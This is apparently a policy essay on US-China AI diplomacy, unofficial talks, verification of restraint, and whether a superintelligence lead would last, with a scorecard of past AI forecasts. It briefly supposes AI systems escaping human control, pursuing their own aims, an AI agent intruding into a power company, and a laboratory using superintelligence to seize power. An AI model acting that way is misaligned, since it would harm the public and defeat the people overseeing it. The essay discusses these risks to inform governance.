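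The 2020 essay does not discuss AGI. Fu had a broader list of concerns by February 2025, when she spoke at an event during the Paris AI summit. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, begins with risks from using AI in fields such as finance and health care, then turns to the risks of future AI. Her third concern is geopolitics. She accuses the United States of "consistent" efforts to block China's technological progress and says these efforts have poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation.

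Fu treats loss of control over AI largely as a result of the US–China rivalry. She recalls telling Kissinger in Beijing in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Rivals in a hurry would probably take more risks, but friendly governments could also build a system that nobody can control, so better relations would solve only part of the problem.

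Like Schmidt and Xu, Fu sees the United States leading in frontier research and China in practical use. Schmidt and Xu see a contest that America might lose, but Fu thinks combining the two strengths would be the best path to safe AI. She also defends open-source models, arguing that outsiders can find their flaws sooner. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the panel with her, worried that criminals would misuse them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to restrict open-weight models once they become dangerous, and Fu's position suggests that Beijing would not readily agree.

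Fu reviews *The Age of AI* in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay that refers to events of September 2025. Like Kissinger and his co-authors, she worries about opaque machines and military escalation, but she complains that the book relies on Western history and gives little attention to developing countries. She does not mention one proposal that those countries might particularly dislike. Gardels reports in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that Kissinger and his co-authors wanted the major AI powers to use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to stop others from acquiring the technology for "unacceptably destructive purposes".

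Geopolitics was still Fu's main subject in 2026. China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* summarizes her reflections on that February's meeting. She wrote that China had resisted American tariffs and technological pressure, but that Washington's strategy in Asia remained fundamentally competitive.

### Zhou Bo on nuclear weapons and drones

Zhou gives priority to nuclear weapons. In an interview apparently from April 2024, summarized in CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*, he said China and the United States had to keep AI out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons. He wanted the two militaries to talk and nuclear states to work toward a shared promise not to use the weapons first. He also wrote about nuclear dangers in an August 2024 essay, *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction* (Zhou, 2024).

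In *What China Wants* (2026), a Stimson Center podcast interview, the host asked Zhou whether AI would be the foundation of state power or the end of human civilization. Zhou said nobody could be sure how AI would evolve, then turned to arms sales. He expected the United States and China to dominate the market because they lead in applying AI, and he guessed that drones might make up a third of military aircraft in ten years. His answer is closer to Petraeus's or Milley's writing than to Kissinger's.

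### A Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", a translator can turn a remark about today's chatbots into a statement about AGI, or the reverse.

CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a bilingual account of Fu's Paris remarks, puts "AGI" next to the Chinese term where she says that China pays close attention to AGI's risks. Her op-ed from the same month has "generative AI" in the equivalent sentence, so readers of the op-ed alone would not know that she had mentioned AGI.

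Other Chinese writers use the term for technology that already exists. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), apply it to a group of technologies exemplified by large language models. The two Shanghai scholars argue that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons overlook how different the technologies are. They also think a Cold War framework leaves out every country except the United States and China, a complaint similar to Fu's about Kissinger's book.

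The ambiguity may explain a contradiction between accounts of Chinese policy. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a CISS report by scholars who are not former officials, write that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Yet according to English accounts, the latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths toward it. Both descriptions could refer to the same Chinese words. The report's Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, avoids the ambiguity in the title of its chapter on the subject by using the Latin letters "AGI".

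According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh noted the same ambiguity. He also acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector, where a secret AGI program would most likely be.

The Trump administration has since created a similar problem in English by often calling AI in general "super intelligence". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains that "SI" is what most people call AI. A US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" might therefore deal mostly with chatbots and drones.

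### How unofficial talks work

Fu and Allen led a "track two" dialogue, meaning talks among people who don't represent their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that Allen then headed, organized it with two other institutions. The group met for a day in Beijing in October 2019, again in Munich in February 2020, and online in October 2020. Its members kept the discussions confidential until the Noema essays appeared.

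Unofficial talks are useful because the participants can't commit their governments to anything. A retired general can suggest a limit on a weapon without his government having to defend or reject the idea. If the other side seems interested, he can take the idea to people he knows in his old ministry. He also has a better sense than most professors of what that ministry would refuse.

The group discussed which targets should be off-limits to AI weapons, how humans should supervise the weapons, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's training data. Both sides agreed that AI weapons should obey the laws of war and operate under "appropriate" human oversight, a term that leaves much room for disagreement. Allen wrote that both saw the main value in learning how the other makes decisions about AI weapons, much as Kissinger saw arms control as a way for rivals to educate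 each other.

In her essay, Fu mentions a more specific idea from later rounds, a ban on AI attacks on civilian sites such as nuclear power plants and large dams. By June 2026 CISS and Brookings had held 14 rounds, and each had published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that unofficial US-China talks now also cover loss of control and biological risks.

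Kissinger visited Beijing in July 2023, at the age of 100, and met both Xi and the defense minister, Li Shangfu, who had refused a formal meeting with the American defense secretary the month before. The visit showed how much access a former official can have when official contacts have broken down. But Kissinger could only pass on what he heard and had no power to negotiate.

### What the talks contributed to the 2024 statement

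In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. He says it took more than a year to negotiate because Beijing distrusts American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would separate China from Russia.

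The timing is consistent with some influence from the unofficial talks. Fu and Allen's group had endorsed human oversight of AI weapons four years earlier, and Sullivan's negotiations must have begun within a few months of Kissinger's visit. Zhou had called for keeping AI out of nuclear weapons before the leaders met.

The public record contains little direct evidence, however, that the unofficial talks produced the agreement. Sullivan calls track two talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement, and he insists that nothing can replace contact between governments. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that the statement echoes a document that France, Britain and the United States had already submitted at a Nonproliferation Treaty meeting, so the negotiators had a model for the wording. The unofficial talks probably did make the idea more familiar in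 Beijing.

### The American case for restraint

Sullivan argues that the United States and China should hold regular senior talks on AI risks while continuing to compete. The first danger he lists is terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons, followed by military systems that start or escalate a war by accident. He sees a powerful AI pursuing its own aims as a more distant danger. Like Fu, he offers no date for AGI.

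Kissinger and Allison had already made some of Sullivan's points about how AI differs from nuclear weapons, including the role of private companies. Sullivan adds that inspectors can tell a power reactor from a bomb program fairly easily, whereas the same AI model may help both a chemist and a terrorist. He also thinks diplomacy has to cover threats from terrorists and from AI itself, while arms control dealt mainly with threats between states. That could make agreement easier in some areas, since neither government gains if a terrorist gets a model that can design viruses.

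Other former officials have gone much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Signatories included Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement is a few lines long and has no plan for enforcing the prohibition. The US government would be very unlikely to accept a prohibition that did not also bind China.

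### How freely retired Chinese officials can speak

Parts of Fu's essay read like a government document. She writes that Xi's thought on diplomacy has guided China's "responsible approach" to AI, lists a series of official initiatives, and criticizes American policy but not Chinese policy. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, likewise cites Kissinger and urges both countries to give up zero-sum thinking. Zhou's views on nuclear weapons also resemble the official position. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a defense ministry spokesman said that humans must control all such weapon systems. American readers won't learn from these essays what Chinese generals really think about AI.

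Fu's caution has some value for a negotiator, though. If an independent scholar in Shanghai proposed letting Americans inspect Chinese data centers, that would reveal little about whether Xi would allow it. A proposal from a former vice minister who rarely departs from official policy is more likely to be one that Beijing would consider.

The limits also leave some room for disagreement. Fu describes American policy as an effort to hold China back, while Zhou told the Stimson Center that he didn't believe containment was Washington's main purpose in Asia. But he was talking about strategy in general, and it is harder to find a retired Chinese officer publicly questioning the PLA's own use of AI.

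The official position can change as well. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The warning is stronger than anything in Fu's Paris remarks. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, it should make loss of control easier for retired officials to discuss in public.

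Sullivan isn't neutral either. He cites China's export controls on rare earths as proof of how sharp the competition has become, but leaves out the American chip controls he helped design, which Fu would have cited instead.

### Restraint that nobody can inspect

Verification is a more serious problem for advocates of restraint, as Sullivan concedes and Kissinger did before him. Even the modest 2024 promise is hard to check. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, write that both countries still disclose little about AI's role in nuclear command and control.

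The promise also covers only the last step, the order itself. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation note that adding AI to nuclear command is far more complex than deciding whether to keep a human in the loop. Both governments could truthfully claim that a human was in control even if software had selected the radar data, classified it as showing an attack and ranked the options before the president gave the order.

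Ordinary military command has the same weakness. The PLA's newspaper regularly assures readers that machines will only assist commanders. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, however, Lim (2026) doubts the PLA can keep that promise. A staff that must decide faster than the enemy's will be tempted to approve whatever the machine recommends.

Some restraint doesn't need verification, because a country benefits from it whatever its rival does. A country that keeps software from launching missiles by mistake is safer even if the other side is reckless. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment recommends this kind of cooperation and calls it "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, similarly want the two governments to exchange technical best practices without negotiating an agreement.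 They would leave export controls and open-source policy off the agenda. That would make the talks easier but exclude the American restrictions that Fu blames for the lack of cooperation.

Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* suggests an emergency hotline. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The Chinese official who answered might not believe the explanation, but he would at least have some reason to question whether the US had hostile intent.

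None of these measures would stop a race to superintelligence. A state that gives up a decisive advantage loses a great deal if its rival cheats, so it needs far better inspections than a state that only agrees to a hotline. The case for restraint is therefore strong for measures against accidents and terrorism, and much weaker for the kind of prohibition that Rice and Mullen endorsed.

### Reactions to the 2026 dialogue

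In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, the first since officials met in Geneva two years earlier. Xiao Qian welcomed the prospect. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), Xiao (2026) observed that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries had begun to talk openly about preparing for AGI. Her Chinese examples were the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Zhipu. She didn't expect talks to end the competition but thought they could keep it from causing a crisis.

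The US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents during Xi's visit to Washington in September, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also warned Washington against drawing an iron curtain around AI, which repeats Fu's complaint about American restrictions in stronger language.

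The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs notes, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, Bessent's description goes far beyond the 2024 statement and would rule out drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their operators, which Schmidt expects every serious military to buy. But VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included this commitment, and China's short record of the meeting adds little. The narrower promise about nuclear weapons is probably worth more, because both governments spent a year negotiating it and then published it.

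Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the idea of human control but that governments had to define which decisions it covers. He complained that nobody had worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Retired officers from both countries could do much of that work in their unofficial talks, without waiting for either government to admit what its systems can do.

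## Whether the first country to reach superintelligence would keep its lead

A government that agrees to hold back gives up its chance to reach superintelligence first, and the value of that chance depends on how long the first country would stay ahead. If the lead would last, a president has a strong reason to race, and a rival has an equally strong reason to sabotage his effort. If others would catch up within a year, he would probably do better to put the AI his country already has into factories and the armed forces. Sullivan and Feldman based their eight worlds partly on this question and left it open.

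### Why the lead might last

In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, an interview from June 2026, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby rejected the argument that nobody would ever catch up with the leader once recursive self-improvement takes hold. According to this argument, each model writes all the code for the next, and the power of the leading models "goes vertical." He thought people at Anthropic held this view particularly strongly.

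Compute could widen the gap further. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal reported that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how well AI chips work together, and China had 15 percent. He wrote that the "middle powers," a group that includes India and Japan but not China, will never catch up if building models still takes enormous amounts of energy, chips and money and if the models also speed up their own development.

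Others apply the argument to China and the United States. In remarks quoted in a Washington Post column, Christopher Brose said in September 2026 that a lead in superintelligence could be impossible to close. He was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not*, and is now president of Anduril, a weapons maker with a stake in the answer. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* likewise warned that falling behind "may mean never catching up".

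Self-improvement alone would not produce this result, though. If China followed the same path as the United States six months behind, it would reach each level of capability six months later, however fast progress became. The lag would grow only if something slowed China down.

A shortage of chips could slow China enough to widen the American lead. Suppose American capability doubles every two months and Chinese capability every four, and China starts six months behind. The United States is then three doublings ahead, or eightfold. China needs twelve months to reach today's American level, and by then American capability has doubled six more times. The lag has grown from six months to twelve, and the difference in capability from eightfold to 64-fold.

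The leader could also use its head start to stop the follower, by sabotaging Chinese laboratories or building defenses that make Chinese missiles useless. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Mallaby points out that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them, so a temporary lead can matter a great deal. But the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

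### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best public evidence for the feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

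The loop that Mallaby described has started, but human researchers still direct the work. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though the pace could rise further.

Employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so they may have been exaggerating. It also describes the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. But if the employees are even roughly right, something other than their working speed, perhaps the wait for experiments to finish, is keeping progress well below 12 times its old rate. METR, however, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck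 ahead.

Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Her forecast depends on the acceleration compounding, and one year in which the pace doubled cannot show whether it will double again. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

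### What the estimates of the lag measure

Estimates of how far China is behind mostly fall between three and eight months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

- **Open against closed models.** Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. This is a comparison between ways of releasing a model, not between countries, although many of the best open models are Chinese.
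- **Cyber tasks.** The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July 2026. That matters to a navy worried about its networks, but a laboratory could be close behind in hacking and further behind in scientific research.
- **Chinese open models against the best American ones.** The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives three to six months, a gap that the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model, and says that Epoch's broader estimates are closer to seven.
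- **Expert judgment.** American experts thought China might be six months behind or less, according to the Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Mallaby said eight.

Schmidt's figure is one of the expert judgments. In the talk transcribed by Meaning in History, which he gave a week after DeepSeek released V4, he said he had thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind. According to "the most recent analysis", he said, China was now no more than six months behind, which he called a nanosecond in his world. He didn't say whose analysis it was.

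None of these estimates account well for secret models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so anyone who compared public models that autumn missed several months of its progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress has barely changed. Chinese companies have private models too. Carlos Perez, a security executive, told The Cipher Brief that the real gap might therefore be smaller or larger than it looks.

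Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* objects to measuring a country's lead in months. It calls such estimates highly subjective and says that countries only months apart are effectively tied. That is fair if AI improves at an ordinary pace, but if it improves fast enough, countries a few months apart could have very different technology.

### The same six months at two speeds

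An invented example shows how much the pace matters. Capability has no agreed unit, so let it mean the length of the programming job that a model can finish without help. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead has

2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's capability.

If the length of job that AI models can finish doubles every twelve months, a country with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. When its model can finish a 40-day job, the follower's can finish a 28-day job, a difference that would decide few wars. If the length doubles every two months, the factor is 2^3, or 8, and the follower's model can finish only a 5-day job.

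| Capability doubles every | Four-month lag | Six-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

The difference between Epoch's figure of four months and Mallaby's of eight matters little when progress is slow, but when progress is fast, the leader's advantage is four times as large on Mallaby's figure as on Epoch's.

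In both cases, however, the follower can finish the 40-day job six months after the leader. A six-month lead therefore gives a country six months to do something its rival can't yet answer. At the slower pace, it probably couldn't do anything that decisive. At the faster pace it might be able to, though being able to do a programming job eight times as long wouldn't necessarily make it eight times as strong in a war.

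If American laboratories now advance at 1.9 times their old pace, as METR's result suggests, a six-month lag covers as much progress as about eleven months did before October 2025. Schmidt's old estimate was twelve to twenty-four months, so China may have caught up much less than his new figure suggests, and perhaps hardly at all. This correction is rough because METR studied one company and counted models that nobody outside it can use, while Schmidt was probably thinking of released models.

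For some uses of a lead, all that matters is how long it lasts. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. With a six-month lead, American laboratories could stop for at most six months before China caught up, whether capability was doubling every two months or every twelve. That is very little time to solve safety problems that researchers have worked on for years.

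### How a follower could catch up

A country that is behind doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can steal a model's weights, or it can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) points out that adversaries can distill publicly released models without breaking into Pentagon systems. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models, most of them open, offer about 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a lower price, and that American companies want Washington to regulate distillation.

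Distillation helps a follower stay close but does little to help it overtake the leader, and it works only on models that outsiders can query. A leader that kept its best models for its own researchers would prevent rivals from distilling them, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Keeping its methods secret would also help. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that publishing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster. If that is right, the lead could last while the methods stay secret, but rivals could copy them if they leaked.

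A follower can also replace chips, though more slowly. Clever software already lets Chinese companies do more with weaker chips, as Schmidt complained, and Beijing is determined to make its own chips. But Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, still see a substantial American lead in hardware and software.

The catch-up argument is hardest to defend if a superintelligence improves itself inside one company and needs no outside users. Nobody outside the company could distill it, and a stolen copy would soon be out of date. But the thief would still have a system that does AI research, and with enough chips could use it to start its own cycle of self-improvement.

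### From a discovery to power

Mallaby's main objection, which is close to Sullivan's case for diffusion, is that a brilliant model on a laboratory's server brings no advantage by itself. A company that adopts it has to settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers will let it use their data. A country needs data centers and power plants to run it widely. He doesn't believe that a model will remove these obstacles, however intelligent it is, and he calls the opposite view the "singularity delusion".

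In the summer of 2026, for example, part of the American military was trying to get rid of software from Anthropic, an American company whose Mythos model was one of the world's best at finding software flaws. During a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use, the Air Force told its contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later, the contractors learned that they didn't have to do so immediately.

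Brose himself has described the factory problem. In Military Times' *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (2026), he said that American forces fired eight to ten years' production of Tomahawk missiles in the first weeks of the war with Iran, and that replacing such weapons can take years. A superintelligence might quickly design a better missile, but someone would still have to make thousands of them, and China's larger industrial base would then be a major advantage. Brose's two positions are compatible only if superintelligence also greatly speeds up production, or if the decisive weapon doesn't come from a factory.

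An agency with a few hundred skilled operators could turn a better model into an advantage in cyber warfare within weeks. The Hindustan Times reported that the National Security Agency went on testing Mythos against American military networks while the Air Force was banning the model's maker, and that the agency was also looking for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. Mallaby's argument is therefore strong for economic growth and conventional forces, but much weaker for the sudden cyberattack that Mitre put first among RAND's five problems.

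### A lead over whom

The lead would probably last longer against some countries than others. In their essay *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and Christopher Ahlberg, a technology executive, define AI sovereignty as the ability to design, train, run, secure and deploy the most advanced AI without anyone else's permission. They see two dominant nations, the United States and China. A country such as Britain, which can use powerful models but can't build them, could fall behind both.

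Even the United States does not meet a strict reading of that definition, because it relies on Taiwanese factories for its chips and, as Mallaby notes, on Dutch machines to make them. He expects the Dutch company, ASML, to obey Washington if forced to choose. But if a war cut off Taiwan, an American lead might last only as long as the country's stock of chips.

The lead might belong to a private laboratory rather than a government. Segal warns that a laboratory that reached superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power itself. If an American laboratory did this, the president would have to negotiate with it even though the United States had beaten China.

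Mallaby worries more about China releasing a dangerous open-weight model than about it overtaking the United States. If a Chinese company releases one as good at hacking as Mythos, criminals everywhere will have it, and nobody will be able to switch it off. The United States could then be less safe even if it kept its lead. He would accept somewhat looser chip controls in exchange for an agreement with Beijing to prevent such releases.

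### What would count as evidence

The most useful indicator is whether China's lag, measured in months, grows as American progress speeds up. If Chinese laboratories stay about six months behind while American laboratories double their pace, the Chinese laboratories have doubled their pace too, and the case for a lasting lead gets weaker. If the lag grows to twelve months and then eighteen, chips or secrecy are probably helping the United States keep its lead, as advocates of racing expect.

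Mythos offers a rough test of how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, or training on the answers of rival models. Mallaby said that for quite a long time almost nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos, which limited what rivals could learn from its answers. He estimates that China lags by eight to fifteen months, so a Chinese equivalent should appear between December 2026 and July 2027, counting from April 2026, when the model alarmed Washington. If one appears by then, Chinese laboratories can keep up without much copying. A long delay would suggest that they had relied on distillation, though Anthropic did release the model more widely for a while, which weakens the test somewhat.

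The evidence to look for inside the American companies is an AI that carries out the most important steps of training its successor without human researchers, followed by a second and third doubling in the pace of development. A pace that levels off at about twice the original would support Mallaby's view. Public benchmarks may not show either outcome in time, because the most important models would be ones their developers had not released.

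## How the authors' forecasts have fared

How urgently governments should act on these strategies depends partly on when AGI might arrive. The authors' past forecasts can help officials judge how far to trust their dates, though most of those forecasts are about dates that haven't arrived yet. Among the few whose dates have passed, forecasts of what AI can do have held up better than forecasts of how fast it would change workplaces and armed forces.

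### The scoring rule

The verdicts below follow five rules.

1. The exact words count, along with any definition the speaker gave.
2. If a forecast gives a range of dates, the deadline is the end of the range.
3. A forecast can come true early, but it is wrong only when the deadline has passed or events have ruled it out.
4. Outsiders must be able to tell whether the event happened. If they could agree on the facts and still disagree about the verdict, the forecast is too vague.
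5. A speaker who reports other people's beliefs gets credit or blame only if he adopts them.

Small changes in wording can change a claim substantially. In July 2025 Schmidt said America would need another 92 gigawatts of power to run AI, according to Smith. By March 2026, in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he described a 92-gigawatt shortage between then and 2030. If America does need another 92 gigawatts and utilities add 60 in time, the shortage would be only 32.

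Schmidt and Xu's statement in August 2025 that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence surpassing humans is too vague to judge. As a hint that AGI was far off, it looks bad after the test results of 2026. But it describes what scientists knew at the time and sets no deadline. Later progress doesn't refute it, because researchers can reach a goal by a path that nobody saw clearly beforehand. Refuting it would require showing that the path was already clear, and experts disagreed about that at the time. Many engineers in San Francisco expected larger models and more compute to be enough, while other researchers thought language models would hit a limit.

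Programmable Mutter quotes that statement beside Schmidt's earlier Wall Street Journal prediction. The prediction is easier to score because readers can check at the end of the decade whether AI equals the world's top scientists.

### The record

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger: driverless cars common within a decade | June 2018 | June 2028 | Robotaxis run in some cities | Too early |
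| NSCAI draft: AGI breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed" | January 2021 | Wrong if AGI arrives before about 2041 | No agreed AGI | Too early |
| NSCAI: Pentagon and intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" | March 2021 | End of 2025 | Quick targeting software, slow approval of new models | A goal, mostly missed |
| Schmidt: computers begin to set their own objectives in fifteen years or so | 2021 | About 2036 | Agents choose their own steps toward goals people set | Too vague |
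| Schmidt: models' hallucinations addressed "in the very short term" | About 2023 | None | Models still make things up | Too vague |
| Kissinger and Allison, reporting some experts: machines set their own objectives within five years | October 2023 | October 2028 | As for Schmidt's 2021 claim | Too vague |
| Milley: "maybe 25% to a third" of the US military robotic in 10 to 15 years | July 2024 | July 2039 | Far below that by budget | Too early |
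| Schmidt: "vast majority of programmers" replaced within a year | April 2025 | April 2026 | Companies still employ programmers | Wrong |
| Schmidt: AI equal to the best graduate students in mathematics within a year | April 2025 | April 2026 | Near-perfect score on very hard problems by September | Probably right |
| San Francisco consensus: AGI in three to five years | April 2025 | April 2030 | Not by the definition given | Too early |
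| San Francisco consensus: superintelligence within six years | April 2025 | April 2031 | Not by the definition given | Too early |
| Schmidt: AI equal to top scientists "likely by the end of the decade" | 2025 | 2030 at the latest | Strong in mathematics, uneven elsewhere | Too early |
| Schmidt: "specialized AI savants in every field within five years" | July 2025 | July 2030 | Some fields, not all | Too early |
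| Schmidt and Xu: no "clear path" to superhuman AI | August 2025 | None | Experts still disagree | Too vague |
| Schmidt: AI that learns on its own within four years | December 2025 | December 2029 | People still direct the research | Too early |
| Schmidt, reporting "many people": "AI mathematicians in the next year" | December 2025 | December 2026 | An OpenAI model had written 722 manuscripts | Right |

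### The programmers

Schmidt made the boldest of these claims in Washington on April 10, 2025, at a summit on AI and biotechnology. SCSP, the nonprofit he chairs, released the talk as a podcast, *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025). In an unofficial transcript, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he says "We believe, as an industry" that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within one year. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* quotes almost the same words. The forecast counts as his because "we" includes him.

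Schmidt was much closer to being right about code than about jobs. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, a month after Schmidt's deadline. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic probably uses AI more heavily than most companies.

Schmidt's account from March 2026 shows why AI had not replaced programmers. A programmer at a startup he was involved with would write a specification and a test, start the AI at seven in the evening, and have a finished program by morning. Schmidt thought the same work at Google would have taken him six months and ten programmers. But the startup still needed someone to decide what to build and how to test it. Schmidt now expected the best programmers to become more valuable, because people still had to control these systems.

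AI may be hurting young workers' job prospects. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. That is a serious problem for new graduates, but it is far from the forecast disappearance of most programmers.

His forecast about mathematics did better. The strongest evidence, discussed below, dates from autumn 2026, so AI may have reached the level of a top graduate student a few months later than he predicted. The similar forecast he reported in December 2025 had a later deadline and is easier to score.

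### Did Schmidt endorse the San Francisco consensus?

In the same April talk, Schmidt defined AGI as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician, and said it would exist within three to five years. He said superintelligence, smarter than all humans combined, would follow within six years of the talk, "just based on scaling". He called this the San Francisco consensus because, he said, everyone who believed it lived there.

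The joke distanced him somewhat from the forecast, but he went on to say that nobody was going to stop the process, that laws and democracy would be too slow to deal with it, and that AI was underhyped. A listener could reasonably have concluded that he agreed with the forecast.

Schmidt spoke in Paris that July. According to RAISE Summit's summary, *Eric Schmidt*, he said many builders expected AI to transform the world in about three years, while his own estimate was about six. In an essay that December, *The San Francisco Consensus*, he warned that a widely held consensus isn't necessarily true. He recalled that many people in Silicon Valley, himself included, had been too optimistic about the internet's effect on society. He then considered what would follow if the consensus was right.

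He seems to report the consensus sympathetically and hold a slower version of it himself. His personal estimate extends to about mid-2031, so the absence of AGI in 2028 would not prove him wrong, nor would it disprove the consensus as he first described it.

The consensus date for superintelligence has also moved earlier in his telling. His April 2025 version gave April 2031 as the latest date. The December essay, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), says many experts expected it in two to five years, or by December 2030. In March 2026 he said the belief in San Francisco was two to three years, or March 2029 at the latest.

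Eric Schmidt's definition of recursive self-improvement became stricter during 2025. In April he said that computers were generating 10 to 20 percent of the code in some laboratories' research programs, and called this recursive self-improvement. Eight months later he used the term for a system that learns without anyone telling it to, and told a Harvard audience that this was "not true today", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). The four-year forecast he made at Harvard had already come true under the April definition, so it is worth scoring only under the stricter one.

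### Milley's robots and the commission's deadline

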